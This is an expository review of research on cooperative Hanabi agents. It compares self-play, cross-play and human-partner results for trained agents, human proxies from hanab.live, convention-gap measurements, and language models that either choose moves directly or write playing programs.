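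An agent with a perfect inter-seed score may still use conventions that others would not understand. Two copies of WTFWThat agree completely, but only because they contain the same hat code. Off-belief learning avoids such arbitrary codes, but its agents still averaged only 3.80 points with the 40 self-play agents. Wolski and colleagues did not test whether separate implementations of off-belief learning agree with each other, which is worth checking because runs of a single program diverged at its higher levels in Cat and Dog.

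## How well do trained agents play with people?

Trained agents score much lower with people than with copies of themselves. In an early trial, an agent that averages about 24 points in self-play scored fewer than 16 with members of a board game club. Later agents have done better, and people rate some of them as good teammates. It is harder to say how close they come to a good human partner, because few studies pair people with agents and nobody has a reliable figure for how well people play with each other.

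### What people know before the first clue

Even beginners look for the intent behind a clue, as Bard and colleagues noted. Many experienced players go on to learn a published system. The one behind most of the data on human play is H-Group's, which players on the website hanab.live use and teach. Fukushima and Puphal list its main parts:

- clues that tell a teammate to play a card, with a rule for which of several marked cards the clue is about;
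- clues that save a card the teammate would otherwise discard next;
- the finesse and its relatives, in which a clue about one card leads a player to play a different one.

Not all players use the whole system. Dizdarević and colleagues describe it as a collection of techniques that people mix and adapt, depending on their skill. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* that people also commonly agree on conventions before a game and discuss the game afterwards. An agent playing with a person for the first time has not had either conversation with them.

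### How well do people score?

Published average scores for human pairs range from 17 to 23.1, although they all come from hanab.live. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) cites an average of 17. Fukushima and colleagues found an average of 18.5 under strict scoring and 20.3 under lenient scoring in 425 two-player games. Dizdarević and colleagues report averages of 23.1 for 101,096 two-player games and 22.9 for 46,525 three-player games.

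Much of this spread probably comes from which games the researchers kept. The lowest two-player score in Dizdarević and colleagues' collection is 1, so it evidently leaves out games that scored zero because the team lost all three lives. In the part they have released, the lowest score is 13. Of Fukushima and colleagues' 425 games, 87 scored below 13. If all 87 were zeros, the other 338 would average 23.3, almost the same as the 23.4 for the released two-player games. So pairs on hanab.live seem to lose all three lives in roughly a fifth of the games they finish and to average about 23 in the rest.

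Bard and colleagues looked informally at online game rooms and saw that people often abandon a game of Hanabi once a perfect score is out of reach, so they compared their agents with hand-written programs instead of people. Fukushima and colleagues started with the 1,500 most recent two-player games on a game site, and 420 of those had no proper ending. They then removed games and plays by known or suspected bots, which cut the sample further.

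The hanab.live logs do not record whether players chatted, hesitated over a move or had seen the same shuffle before. People who play on the site have often studied conventions, so their scores are weak evidence of how well casual players would do.

### The Other-Play trial

Hu and colleagues ran a small trial with people when they introduced Other-Play, the training method that stops agents from giving particular colours private meanings. They recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, in random order, and knew nothing about either. They used each deck twice, once with each agent and with a different person each time, so neither agent got easier deals.

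| | Other-Play agent | Self-play agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average lenient score | 15.75 | 9.15 |
| Games lost on the third life | 45% | 85% |
| Decks on which it scored higher | 15 | 3 |

The agents tied on the other two decks. A difference this consistent is unlikely to be luck, even with only 20 games each. But the lenient score overstates how well both agents played. Under the strict score, the Other-Play agent could have averaged at most 13.75 points and the self-play agent at most 3.75, even if every game they survived had been perfect.

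The self-play agent's result suggests that cross-play is not a reliable substitute for tests with people. The agent averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, but less than half that with the club members.

Hu and colleagues' trial included no hand-written agent, so it does not show that learned agents had become better partners than hand-written ones. It also included no pairs of people for comparison. According to Siu and colleagues, two hand-written agents designed to communicate as people do had already averaged about 15 points with people, in experiments with hundreds of participants.

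### Similar scores, different opinions

In 2021, Siu and colleagues made the missing comparison between a trained agent and a hand-written one as partners for people. They recruited 29 adults, most of whom considered themselves experienced players. After a practice game, each person played three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, a hand-written program that tracks what is publicly known. Participants were not told which partner was which, and the order varied. They answered questions after each game and compared the two partners at the end.

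The researchers found no significant difference in score between the learned agent and SmartBot, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better, felt that it understood them better and thought it was the better Hanabi player. Of the final questions, only the one about which partner took more mental effort had no clear winner. The researchers had expected the learned agent to score higher and to be the more popular partner.

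Three people scored 24 with the Other-Play agent, yet all three preferred SmartBot as strongly as the scale allowed. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with the Other-Play agent and 35 with SmartBot. Experienced players disliked the Other-Play agent most, while novices rated the two agents about equally. One participant said, "At this point, I don't know what the point is," after watching the Other-Play agent discard cards they had given clues about.

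This is good evidence that people's opinions of an agent don't always match their scores with it. It is weaker evidence that the two agents were equally good, because with 29 people and uncontrolled decks, the study could easily have missed a difference of a point or two. The study also tested only one learned agent, so it could not show that people dislike learned partners in general.

A larger experiment by the same group suggests that they don't. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) analysed games played by 241 participants. Each person played four games with each of two agents, and the first game with each agent did not count. The eight agents included SmartBot, an Other-Play agent, three levels of off-belief learning and a program that moved at random. Participants rated each partner on teamwork, trust, predictability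 and mutual understanding.

The off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings. SmartBot and the Other-Play agent were rated about equally, and the random program was rated lowest. The off-belief agents also scored higher with people than the Other-Play agent did, even though the Other-Play agent had done better with a mixed pool of other programs, averaging 16.4 points to 13.5 for level 4 of off-belief learning. An agent's results with other programs were therefore a poor predictor of its results with people.

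The researchers checked how well several measures predicted the ratings. These are the correlations without the random program, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one:

| Measure | Correlation with teamwork rating |
|---|---|
| Score with the person | 0.20 |
| Self-play score | 0.17 |
| Cross-play score, same algorithm | 0.23 |
| Cross-play score, other algorithms | 0.05 |
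| Variety of the agent's actions | 0.30 |
| How often it discards a card it knows is playable | −0.20 |

A correlation of 0.20 means the score accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings. Visible blunders seem to matter more than their frequency would suggest. Participants could press a button whenever a partner's move looked questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the agent had enough information to determine that the card would not fit.

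Only the first row uses scores from games with people. The other rows use one average per agent from games between programs, so they compare at most seven agents, excluding the random program. With so few agents, a correlation may reflect some other feature of the ones people liked. Siu and colleagues suggest using such measures to shape an agent's reward during training, but they would first need to change one measure at a time and see whether people's opinions of the agent changed too.

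Neither experiment included a human partner, but *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) did. Its 94 participants each played two games with another person, two with a rule-based program called Piers and two with a Rainbow agent that had learned by playing with Piers. Its purpose was to develop questionnaires about cooperation, not to rank Hanabi agents, but researchers need this kind of comparison to tell whether people would rate a human stranger as low as they rate an agent.

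### Learning from human games

An agent can also learn from records of people playing. The simplest method is behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to predict a person's move from what that person had seen. The agent plays the move to which the network gives the highest probability. It picks up human conventions but also copies mistakes, and it may play badly in positions that were rare in its training games.

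A common next step is to keep the clone fixed and use reinforcement learning to train a partner for it. The clone is an imperfect model of people, so the new agent may not be the ideal partner for them. It can learn odd moves that happen to make the clone do something useful but may just confuse a person.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, deal with this by keeping the agent close to human play at every stage. Their method, piKL3, weighs how valuable a move appears against how likely a person would be to make it. It chooses the action a with the highest

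Q(a | τⁱ) + λ ln π_H(a | τⁱ),

where Q is the estimated number of points still to come and π_H is the probability that the human clone would take the action. The number λ sets the importance of human habits. Suppose people would name red 60% of the time and name 3s only 10% of the time, but naming 3s appears to be worth 0.2 points more. The agent names 3s only if λ is below about 0.11. With a higher λ it follows the human habit.

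The method has three steps:

1. Starting from a clone, the researchers generate games in which the players search for better moves under this rule, with different values of λ. They train a new model on those games and repeat. This gives a range of partners, from average players to very strong ones that still play in a human style.
2. They train an agent to play well with these partners, again using the rule to discourage moves that people would not make.
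3. When the agent plays, it also searches, with a high λ. The search mostly leaves its habits alone but can catch a disastrous move in an unfamiliar position.

The original clone averaged 19.72 points in self-play. The improved models averaged between 21.81 and 22.66, with lower values of λ giving higher scores.

Hu and colleagues then tested piKL3 with people in two experiments. In the first, it played with strangers of mixed ability, without warm-up games, and did better than human experts who played with the same group. In the second, experts played repeatedly with piKL3 and with an agent trained in the ordinary way as a partner for a clone, and piKL3 did better. The first experiment is the closest evidence here that an agent can be a better partner for a stranger than an expert is. Other groups have not been able to check it. Siu and colleagues wanted to include piKL3 in their 2025 experiment,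 but its creators had not released it, citing difficulties over human data they had purchased.

Designers can also supply conventions directly. Bredell and colleagues (2025), cited by Fukushima and colleagues, add human-style conventions to the set of actions an agent can choose from. In principle, the agent then doesn't have to learn how to send a signal and how to interpret it at the same time. But this helps the agent play with people only if they use the same conventions.

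### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

Dizdarević and colleagues designed the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge as a test that anyone could repeat without recruiting participants. It replaces people with human proxies, which are agents trained to play as people do. They built four proxies, two for two-player games and two for three-player games, from 147,621 games on hanab.live whose players used H-Group conventions.

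Each proxy began as a clone. Since the colours are interchangeable, the researchers shuffled them during training to get more out of the data. They then improved the clone through self-play with PPO, minimising

(1 − λ) × L_PPO + λ × KL(π_clone, π_proxy).

The first part is PPO's usual training loss, and the second grows as the proxy departs from the clone. The weight λ was between 0.1 and 0.3. When λ was zero, the agents soon forgot how to play well even with themselves, and as they recovered they developed habits that did not suit the clones.

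The second stage helped most with three players. The three-player clones scored zero in about 71% of their self-play games, while the finished proxies did so in fewer than 1%. In self-play, the two-player proxies averaged 22.6 and 23.0 points, and the three-player proxies averaged 20.9 and 21.2.

To check that the proxies still played like people, Dizdarević and colleagues compared them with the clones and with the human games:

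- The proxies and the clones generally played well together, although some games failed completely.
- In games kept out of training, the two-player proxies predicted the person's exact move 63% of the time, 3 to 8 percentage points less often than the clones. The person's move was among their top four choices 95% of the time. The three-player proxies predicted the exact move 43% to 44% of the time.
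- Proxies and people gave clues about equally often when they had a token, and knew about as much about the cards they played.

These checks rule out a proxy that no longer plays like a human. They are less likely to detect the loss of a rare convention, because that would hardly change an average.

The researchers released 3,079 of the games (1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three) and kept the rest private, along with the proxies. A team registers its experiment in advance, receives a key and gets a single run of 1,000 games through an online interface. This prevents anyone from tuning an agent to the proxies by trial and error. Because the public dataset is small, the challenge also partly tests how much an agent can learn from a few human games. An optional second part asks agents to predict people's moves in unseen games.

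The table shows the trained baselines' scores when playing with the proxies, with medians in brackets. Methods marked "open games" used 1,000 of the released games for each team size. Fictitious co-play trains one agent to play with a population of self-play agents, including earlier versions of them.

| Method | Human data | 2 players | 3 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | none | 21.04 (22) | – |
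| Partner for a clone | open games | 19.41 (20) | 11.89 (12) |
| Fictitious co-play | none | 14.01 (16) | 11.55 (6) |
| Other-Play | none | 13.91 (19) | 12.87 (18) |
| Clone improved by PPO | open games | 12.76 (15) | 14.03 (16) |
| Independent PPO | none | 10.16 (14) | 6.34 (0) |
| Clone | open games | 2.12 (0) | 3.31 (0) |
| Partner for a clone | full dataset | 22.59 (23) | 18.80 (19) |
| The proxies themselves | full dataset | 22.76 (23) | 20.86 (21) |

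With two players, off-belief learning used no human games but beat every method that used 1,000 of them. This agrees with the high ratings people gave its agents in 2025. The second-to-last row shows that human data can work very well if there is enough of it. An agent trained as a partner for a clone scored about three points higher with two players, and seven higher with three, when the clone had learned from the full dataset.

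Other-Play's median was five points above its mean in both settings. It usually coordinated well with the proxies but lost some games outright, much as it had with the club members in 2020.

Agents that predicted people's moves well did not necessarily play well with them. The clone was the best baseline at the prediction task but the worst at the game. The agent trained as a partner for a clone was among the worst predictors, yet it had the second-highest two-player score of the methods limited to the open games. An agent can be a good partner without making the moves a person would make, as long as the person can work with the moves it does make.

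### Measuring what people read into clues

A score shows whether a team succeeded, but not whether its players understood more than the clues literally stated. Fukushima and colleagues measure this with what they call the convention gap. For every card a player plays, they calculate the chance of a misplay from the clues and visible cards alone, as in the earlier example where it was 5 in 8. They then compare the average prediction with what happened:

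convention gap = average predicted misplay rate − actual misplay rate.

The gap should be zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only the game record, and the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content. The researchers measured this gap in the 425 human games on hanab.live, an older collection of 2,040 games between people and three hand-written agents, and simulated games between hand-written agents.

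| Who played the card | Plays | Predicted misplays | Actual misplays | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 9,017 | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |
| People with agents | 15,472 | 39.1% | 22.7% | 16.4 |
| Agents with agents | 62,479 | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

People regularly play cards that would look risky if hints were taken literally, and these plays usually succeed. The hand-written agents mostly played cards they knew were safe.

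The people in the second row did much better with some agents than with others. The software picked one of three partners at random for each game. Two of them, Full and Intentional, chose clues to prompt a particular action from the person, while the third, Outer, just gave informative clues. People took similar risks with all three, with predicted misplay rates of 38% to 41%, but they actually failed on 14% of their plays with Full, 18% with Intentional and 34% with Outer. The difference also appeared between games that the same person played with different partners. People evidently read intent into clues, which helps them only if the partner chose those clues to prompt an action.

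A positive gap does not prove the player understood the partner. If one player gives clues only about playable cards and the other always plays whatever a clue touches, the gap will be positive without any reasoning about intent. A larger gap does not necessarily mean a better team either. Level 5 of off-belief learning averages 24.2 points, compared with 18.5 in the human games, but its gap is smaller, at 21.7 percentage points.

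To find the source of that difference, Fukushima and Puphal sorted plays by what had just happened. People and level-5 agents were much alike in common situations. When a player played a card right after the partner identified it by colour, the gap was about 40 points for both. They differed much more when a colour clue had pointed to some other card. People made 2.6% of their plays in this situation, with a gap of 61 points, while level-5 agents made 0.3% of theirs, with a gap of 14 points.

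Most of these human plays fit the pattern of a finesse. In 193 cases, a player responded to a colour clue about another card by playing a card that no clue had touched. Based only on the literal information in the clues, 69.6% of those plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did. The researchers repeated the analysis on the 1,858 open two-player games from the challenge and found the same pattern.

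People who have barely played together can do this too. In the hanab.live sample, pairs who played together only once, and whose members appeared in at most two games, still had an overall gap of 22 points. Level-1 off-belief agents from separate training runs had a gap of about 1. Neither kind of pair had much shared history, but the people had probably learned the same system beforehand.

Fukushima and Puphal also tested how much level 5 depends on its own conventions by forbidding certain plays. Blocking eight kinds of high-gap play one at a time lowered the score by amounts that added up to 0.77 points, while blocking all eight together lowered it by 1.84. When only one kind was blocked, the agents often made the play a turn or two later, so the partner's message still got through.

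### Can a proxy stand in for a person?

A proxy could lose a convention like the finesse, because people rarely use it. Fukushima and Puphal trained a clone on 1,700 of the challenge's open games and measured its convention gap. The clone had kept the common habit of playing a new card after a colour clue, with a gap of 60 points. On plays that followed a colour clue about a different card, its gap was −6, compared with 61 for people. When it played its newest card and no clue had touched that card, the play failed 95.5% of the time.

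They conclude that cloning preserves frequent conventions and loses rare ones, but the experiment doesn't show whether the clone forgot the finesse or attempted it with the wrong partner. The clone was too weak to play with itself, so they paired it with a level-5 agent, which hardly ever sets up a finesse. A player who expected one from that partner would fail however well they had learned the convention. People had similar trouble in the older games with hand-written agents. When they played a card that no clue had touched, they misplayed 84% of the time, while the rate expected from the literal evidence was 72%.

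The study did not test the challenge's own proxies, which learned from far more games and then improved through self-play. It did find that clones of level-5 agents copied those agents more faithfully when given more data. It is still unknown whether the proxies use the finesse as people do, and this is hard for outsiders to check because the interface is private.

Proxies trained on human games probably also miss how people change their effort or strategy once they stop trusting a partner, as Siu and colleagues point out. In the 2021 experiment, some people gave up on working with the Other-Play agent. A proxy does take its partner's earlier moves into account, but it learned from games in which everyone started with basic competence.

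The challenge is a sensible way to compare agents cheaply, and an agent that fails with the proxies is unlikely to suit players who use H-Group conventions. A high score is weaker evidence that an agent will play well with people, especially beginners or those who use other conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues say that the real validation still has to come from people who play with the proxies and compare them with human partners.

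## How well do language models play Hanabi?

Language models play Hanabi worse than agents trained specifically for the game. In a large test of models from 2025, the best averaged about 15 to 18 points when they chose each move themselves. Newer models have written programs that average about 20 points when paired with copies of themselves. A language model can also read a description of people's conventions and write a program that follows them. With a partner that uses those conventions, such programs score about 20 points, while strong self-play agents score 4 or 5.

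Researchers have used language in Hanabi in three ways. Some train an agent as usual but let it read the game as text. Others ask a language model to choose every move. Most recently, others have had language models write programs that play on their own.

### A trained agent that reads text

Most trained agents receive the game as a long string of numbers. An extra player changes the layout of that string and adds new actions, so a network built for two players can't play a three-player game. Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues avoided this problem in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) with R3D2, an agent that reads a written description of the position.

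The text description of the game lists the lives and tokens, the stacks, the other players' hands and what the clues have revealed. Adding a player makes the description longer but doesn't otherwise change it. Actions are short phrases, such as "reveal blue 2", which means telling player 2 which of their cards are blue.

R3D2 has one network for the description and another for the action. Each starts with two layers of TinyBERT, a small language model, followed by a memory of earlier turns. R3D2 multiplies the two outputs, and further layers turn the result into an estimate of the points still to come. It repeats this for every legal action and picks the one with the highest estimate, so the number of actions can vary from game to game.

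R3D2 learns by Q-learning in self-play, without special preparation for unfamiliar partners. Sudhakar and colleagues trained a separate agent for each team size and another agent on all four sizes, with the same total amount of training. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that R3D2 averages 20 or more points in self-play with two to four players and about 18 with five. These scores are several points below those of the best trained agents, which average more than 24.

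R3D2 plays much better with unfamiliar partners than ordinary Q-learning agents do. Two-player R3D2 agents from separate training runs scored about as well together as they did with copies of themselves. Agents trained for different team sizes could also play on the same team. The agent trained on all four team sizes was a better partner for agents trained by other methods than the agents trained on a single size were. R3D2 also scored higher with off-belief agents than ordinary Q-learning or Other-Play agents did.

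Sudhakar and colleagues attribute these results to describing the game in text. If red and green swap places, only a few words of the description change, which should help the network treat the two positions alike. But text input was not enough by itself, since a version that received the same descriptions but chose from a fixed, numbered list of actions scored lower in cross-play and adapted less well to new team sizes.

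The comparison used only three runs of each method. High-entropy PPO has since achieved similar agreement without text, so text is one way to make separately trained agents compatible, but it isn't necessary. R3D2's more distinctive result is that one agent can play at every team size.

### A language model that chooses each move

Sudhakar and colleagues also tested language models as players. When they gave GPT-4 the position and the legal moves, it kept its lives for a long time but struggled to score more than 3 or 4 points. Small language models that they retrained for Hanabi did better, averaging about 10.

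Much of the later improvement came with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Ramesh and colleagues tested 17 language models, some of them reasoning models, in January 2026. In each game, separate copies of one model filled all the seats. Each model played ten games at each team size, with the same shuffles for every model. The researchers used the lenient score.

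They wrote three prompts, named after characters from the Sherlock Holmes stories:

- **Watson** gives the model the current position and what clues have directly said about each card.
- **Sherlock** adds deductions from the game software, general advice on strategy and an instruction to estimate the probabilities for each card.
- **Mycroft** leaves out the deductions and makes the model keep its own notes, which it gets back on its next turn.

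Suppose a player holds a yellow 2 and a red 5, and a teammate names red. Watson states that the second card is red. Sherlock adds that the first card is not red and lists what that card could still be. With Mycroft, the model has to work this out and write it down.

Reasoning models generally averaged more than 13 points across team sizes, and the others fewer than 10. The best averages were about 15 to 18. With the Sherlock prompt, Grok-3-mini averaged 18.0 with three players and 17.4 with four. Ten games are too few to rank models that differ by a point or so, but the gap between the two groups is large. The lenient score helps some models more than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro played aggressively until it had one life left, and sometimes lost that life before the deck ran out. Those games would count as zero under the strict score.

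Extra information did not help every model. The Sherlock prompt raised the averages of Grok-3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro by about 2.7 points, but o4-mini's by only 0.6. It lowered the scores of all but one of the non-reasoning models, including Claude Sonnet 3.7's by 4.1 points. In a separate test, Grok-3-mini played the same five-player deal ten times with each of several prompts. It averaged 12.2 with Watson and 16.1 with Sherlock. With a prompt from an earlier benchmark it averaged 14.5, which rose to 15.4 when the researchers removed the software's deductions from that prompt.

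A score depends on both the model and its prompt. An earlier benchmark reported a two-player score of 6 for DeepSeek-R1, while Ramesh and colleagues measured 14.2 with a simple prompt.

Keeping track of the game was a weakness even for the best models. When they had to maintain their own notes, their averages fell compared with Sherlock:

| Model | Change in average score with Mycroft |
|---|---|
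| o3 | −1.2 |
| Grok-3-mini | −2.1 |
| o4-mini | about −3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about −3.7 |

Mycroft also requires longer answers and withholds what the other players know, so this comparison doesn't test memory alone. It still shows that scores achieved with the software's deductions, which human players don't get, overstate how well these models could play on their own.

Mixed teams of language models avoided the sharp drop in score that often occurs when different self-play agents are mixed. With Mycroft, all-o4-mini teams averaged 11.3 points and all-Grok-3-mini teams averaged 14.9. Replacing one o4-mini with Grok-3-mini produced scores between the two. In five-player games, this replacement raised the team's score by about 1.7 points, although Grok-3-mini took only a fifth of the turns.

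These models may have played well together because they had few private conventions to disagree about. Level-1 off-belief agents also take clues literally, and they play equally well with copies of themselves and with agents from other training runs. But Ramesh and colleagues tried only one pair of models, so other pairs might not play together as well.

They also trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters. They collected about 6,000 examples from games played by o3, and another language model rated each possible move. They then used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen3-4B for choosing highly rated moves. With the Sherlock prompt, its average rose by 7.5 points, from about 5 to 12, which put it ahead of GPT-4.1 and about three points behind o4-mini. With Mycroft, it rose by 6.6 points, from about 2 to 8. These averages come from only five games at each team size,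 but the improvement is large. Training on the ratings worked much better than training the model to imitate games by o3 and Grok-3-mini, which raised its average by only about 21%.

The scores in this evaluation show what language models could do in 2025, and the newer models that have replaced them may do better. The newest models covered here have played full-size Hanabi differently, by writing a program in advance to play the game.

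### A language model that writes the player

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi et al., 2026) tested coding agents, which are language models with tools for editing files and running code. Each agent received the rules, a description of what players can see and do, and a template for the program it would write. It could run test games between copies of the program but had no internet access and couldn't see the simulator's code.

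The agent had to write a program that would score well with programs from other runs. It never tested its program with those partners and had only self-play scores as a guide. Within two hours, it submitted the version it predicted would score best. That program then played without help from the language model. Each model did this six times, each time starting from scratch with a differently worded prompt. In a second version of the experiment, the agent also received H-Group's basic rules for interpreting clues, called the Level 1 conventions, with worked examples.

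Some of the programs explicitly model their partner. One by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, written without the H-Group conventions, predicts which card the partner would discard without a clue and after each possible clue. It favours clues that would keep the partner from discarding an important card. It also treats some clues as a sign that a card is playable, but gives this less weight after one such play fails and none after two. A program by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, written with the conventions, allows for a clue to mean either that the card should be played or that it should be saved. If its model of the partner's beliefs conflicts with the partner's actual cards, it falls back on what the clues literally state.

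The table gives average strict scores for two-player games. The human proxies are the two agents trained on games from hanab.live. The Will-Hanabi bot is a program from the Hanabi community, set here to follow the Level 1 conventions. In this test, the proxies average 23.80 points in self-play and the bot averages 21.05.

| Agent | Given H-Group conventions | Self-play | Between runs | With human proxies | With Will-Hanabi bot |
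|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | no | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| High-entropy PPO | no | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | no | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Off-belief learning, level 6 | no | 24.35 | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | no | 21.93 | 18.74 | 15.53 | 7.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | yes | 18.59 | 18.26 | 16.92 | 18.54 |
| GPT-6 Astra | no | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
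| GPT-6 Astra | yes | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | no | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | yes | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid with Astra's program | yes | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
| Hybrid with Fable's program | yes | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

High-entropy PPO almost solves the problem of cooperating across runs, yet it scores only 11.64 with the human proxies and 4.41 with the Will-Hanabi bot. Its agents agree with each other on conventions that other players don't use. Claude Fable 5.1's programs score more than three points lower across runs, but with the conventions they score 18.17 with the proxies and 20.25 with the bot, which is within a point of what the bot scores with a copy of itself.

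The supplied conventions added 5.4 points to Fable's score and 7.9 to Astra's when they played with the Will-Hanabi bot. The conventions had little effect with the human proxies. Astra's score rose by 0.9 and Fable's fell by 1.2, and neither change is large compared with the uncertainty in the averages. The proxies were trained on data from people who mixed and adapted H-Group's techniques, so a strict reading of Level 1 may suit the proxies less well than it suits the bot.

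Off-belief learning also performs very differently with the two kinds of partner. At level 4 it scores 19.70 with the proxies, more than any unassisted program by a language model, but only 5.19 with the bot. A good result with one supposedly human-like partner is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will do with another.

### Using the program to guide self-play

A written program can follow conventions but plays the rest of the game less well than a trained network. Chirra and colleagues suspect that this is because it is hard to write code that updates beliefs correctly over a long game. Their hybrid method trains a new network through self-play and uses the program as a guide. Training minimises

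L(θ) = L_SP(θ) + λ L_CE(θ), where L_CE(θ) = −E[ln π_θ(a_code | τ)].

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, and L_SP is the usual self-play loss, which falls as the team scores more. The action a_code is what the program would do after history τ, and π_θ(a_code | τ) is the probability the network gives that action. The average E is taken over positions from the network's own games. The weight λ is 0.2, and the underlying training method is high-entropy PPO.

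If the network gives the program's action a probability of 50%, L_CE is 0.69 and adds 0.14 to the loss. At 5%, L_CE is 3.0 and adds 0.60. The network can learn to choose a different action if it earns enough extra points. But many conventions are about equally good in self-play, so even a mild preference can determine which one the network learns.

The hybrids kept most of the strengths of both methods. They scored about 24 points when agents from different training runs played together, close to high-entropy PPO, and nearly 22 with the Will-Hanabi bot, more than the bot scores with itself. Their results with the human proxies were the best in the table.

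That last result is impressive because the hybrids learned from a description of human conventions, without records of human games. However, it may not be the best score that any agent has achieved with the proxies. In Dizdarević and colleagues' study, an agent trained to partner a clone of human players scored 22.59. The two studies can't be compared exactly, because level-4 off-belief learning also scored over a point higher in that study than in the hybrids' study.

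The advantage of the hybrid over the program was smaller in larger teams:

| Players | PPO: between runs | PPO: with bot | Astra's program: between runs | Astra's program: with bot | Hybrid: between runs | Hybrid: with bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24.59 | 7.18 | 22.41 | 22.72 | 24.34 | 22.91 |
| 4 | 24.43 | 8.85 | 22.45 | 22.40 | 24.10 | 22.28 |
| 5 | 23.60 | 11.94 | 21.64 | 20.91 | 23.03 | 20.03 |

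In five-player games with the bot, the hybrid did slightly worse than the program that had guided it. Self-play may have led the hybrid to follow the conventions less closely, though the experiment doesn't test this.

Some agents with the H-Group material also learned to finesse. Chirra and colleagues counted how often a simple finesse was available in three-player games and how often the team used it. PPO agents never started one. Astra's programs completed 32% of their opportunities with the conventions and none without them. The hybrid based on Astra's program completed 45%, close to the Will-Hanabi bot's 48%.

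Chances to finesse came up on fewer than 0.4% of turns, roughly once in four or five games, so they can't account for much of the score. The programs' play on these turns is more useful as evidence that they follow the written conventions even when a mistake would barely change the average score. Earlier learned agents needed a specially designed search to finesse regularly.

### Simple games that language models fail

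Hayler and colleagues, from the same Oxford research group, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They gave language models nine small games, each designed to isolate one kind of coordination problem. Some models chose each action directly, and others wrote a program to play the game without being able to test it. Although the researchers told the models in the prompts that they would play with independently developed partners, both kinds of agent often failed to coordinate.

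In Cat and Dog, Alice should give up some reward to remove the barrier when Bob is a stranger. Many models instead used the light signal, which loses no reward, and concluded that their code was the "natural" one. As Alice, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning, then chose "on" to mean cat. GPT-5.2, as Bob, treated dog as the natural meaning of "on".

The programs had the same problem. Some put the words in alphabetical order and matched "cat" with "on" and "dog" with "off". Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, which matched "cat" with "off". Programs written by five models averaged 9.75 points in self-play, 2.41 when paired with another program by the same model and −0.51 when paired with programs by other models.

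A model with a consistent idea of what is natural should at least be able to cooperate with itself. Hayler and colleagues tested this by telling models that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 then removed the barrier in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%. In the rest, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from the light.

Hayler and colleagues had language models choose each move in a reduced game of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks, three tokens and a single life. Most failures came from assuming a convention that the partner didn't share. For example, the receiver of a clue often assumed that every marked card was meant to be played, when the giver wasn't following that rule.

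The researchers prevented the mistake in Cat and Dog by adding a short set of principles to the prompt, including a warning against signals that could just as well mean the opposite. When programs written by different models played together, these instructions raised their average score from −0.51 to 4.46. But the instructions did not improve scores in the reduced version of Hanabi. Players there need to form some expectations about each other, and advice to avoid arbitrary conventions doesn't specify which ones.

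Language models did well at the game with the trampoline and the tiger, where standard learning algorithms usually get stuck. Several models found the solution by reasoning about both players at once.

### Newer models, more testing or prior knowledge?

The two papers gave different models different tasks, which may explain why their results seem to disagree. In Hayler and colleagues' main experiments, models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote each program in one attempt. Chirra and colleagues used newer models and let them test and revise their work. They also compared three stages with the same models, which helps to separate the effect of newer models from the effect of testing and revision. The table gives the average two-player Hanabi scores between runs, without supplied conventions.

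| Model | Written in one step, without tools | First version submitted for testing | After repeated testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6.98 | 5.51 | 13.19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.66 | 13.72 | 18.74 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 18.91 | 15.97 | 19.43 |

Repeated testing nearly doubled Luna's score but added only half a point to Astra's. In Hanabi, the choice of model made more difference than testing, and Astra's untested program scored higher than the other two models' tested programs. Tools didn't help without feedback. The first submitted versions were worse than the programs written in one step, perhaps because an agent that can revise its work may submit a rough draft first.

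Testing helped more consistently across the full set of games, improving on the first submission in all 30 pairings of model and game and beating the program written in one step in 25 of them.

Weaker models also had trouble using written conventions. Luna's score fell from 13.19 to 0.93 when it received the H-Group material, and GPT-5.5's fell from 12.97 to 7.42. Misapplying a convention can be worse than not having one, because a player who wrongly reads a clue as "play" will lose lives.

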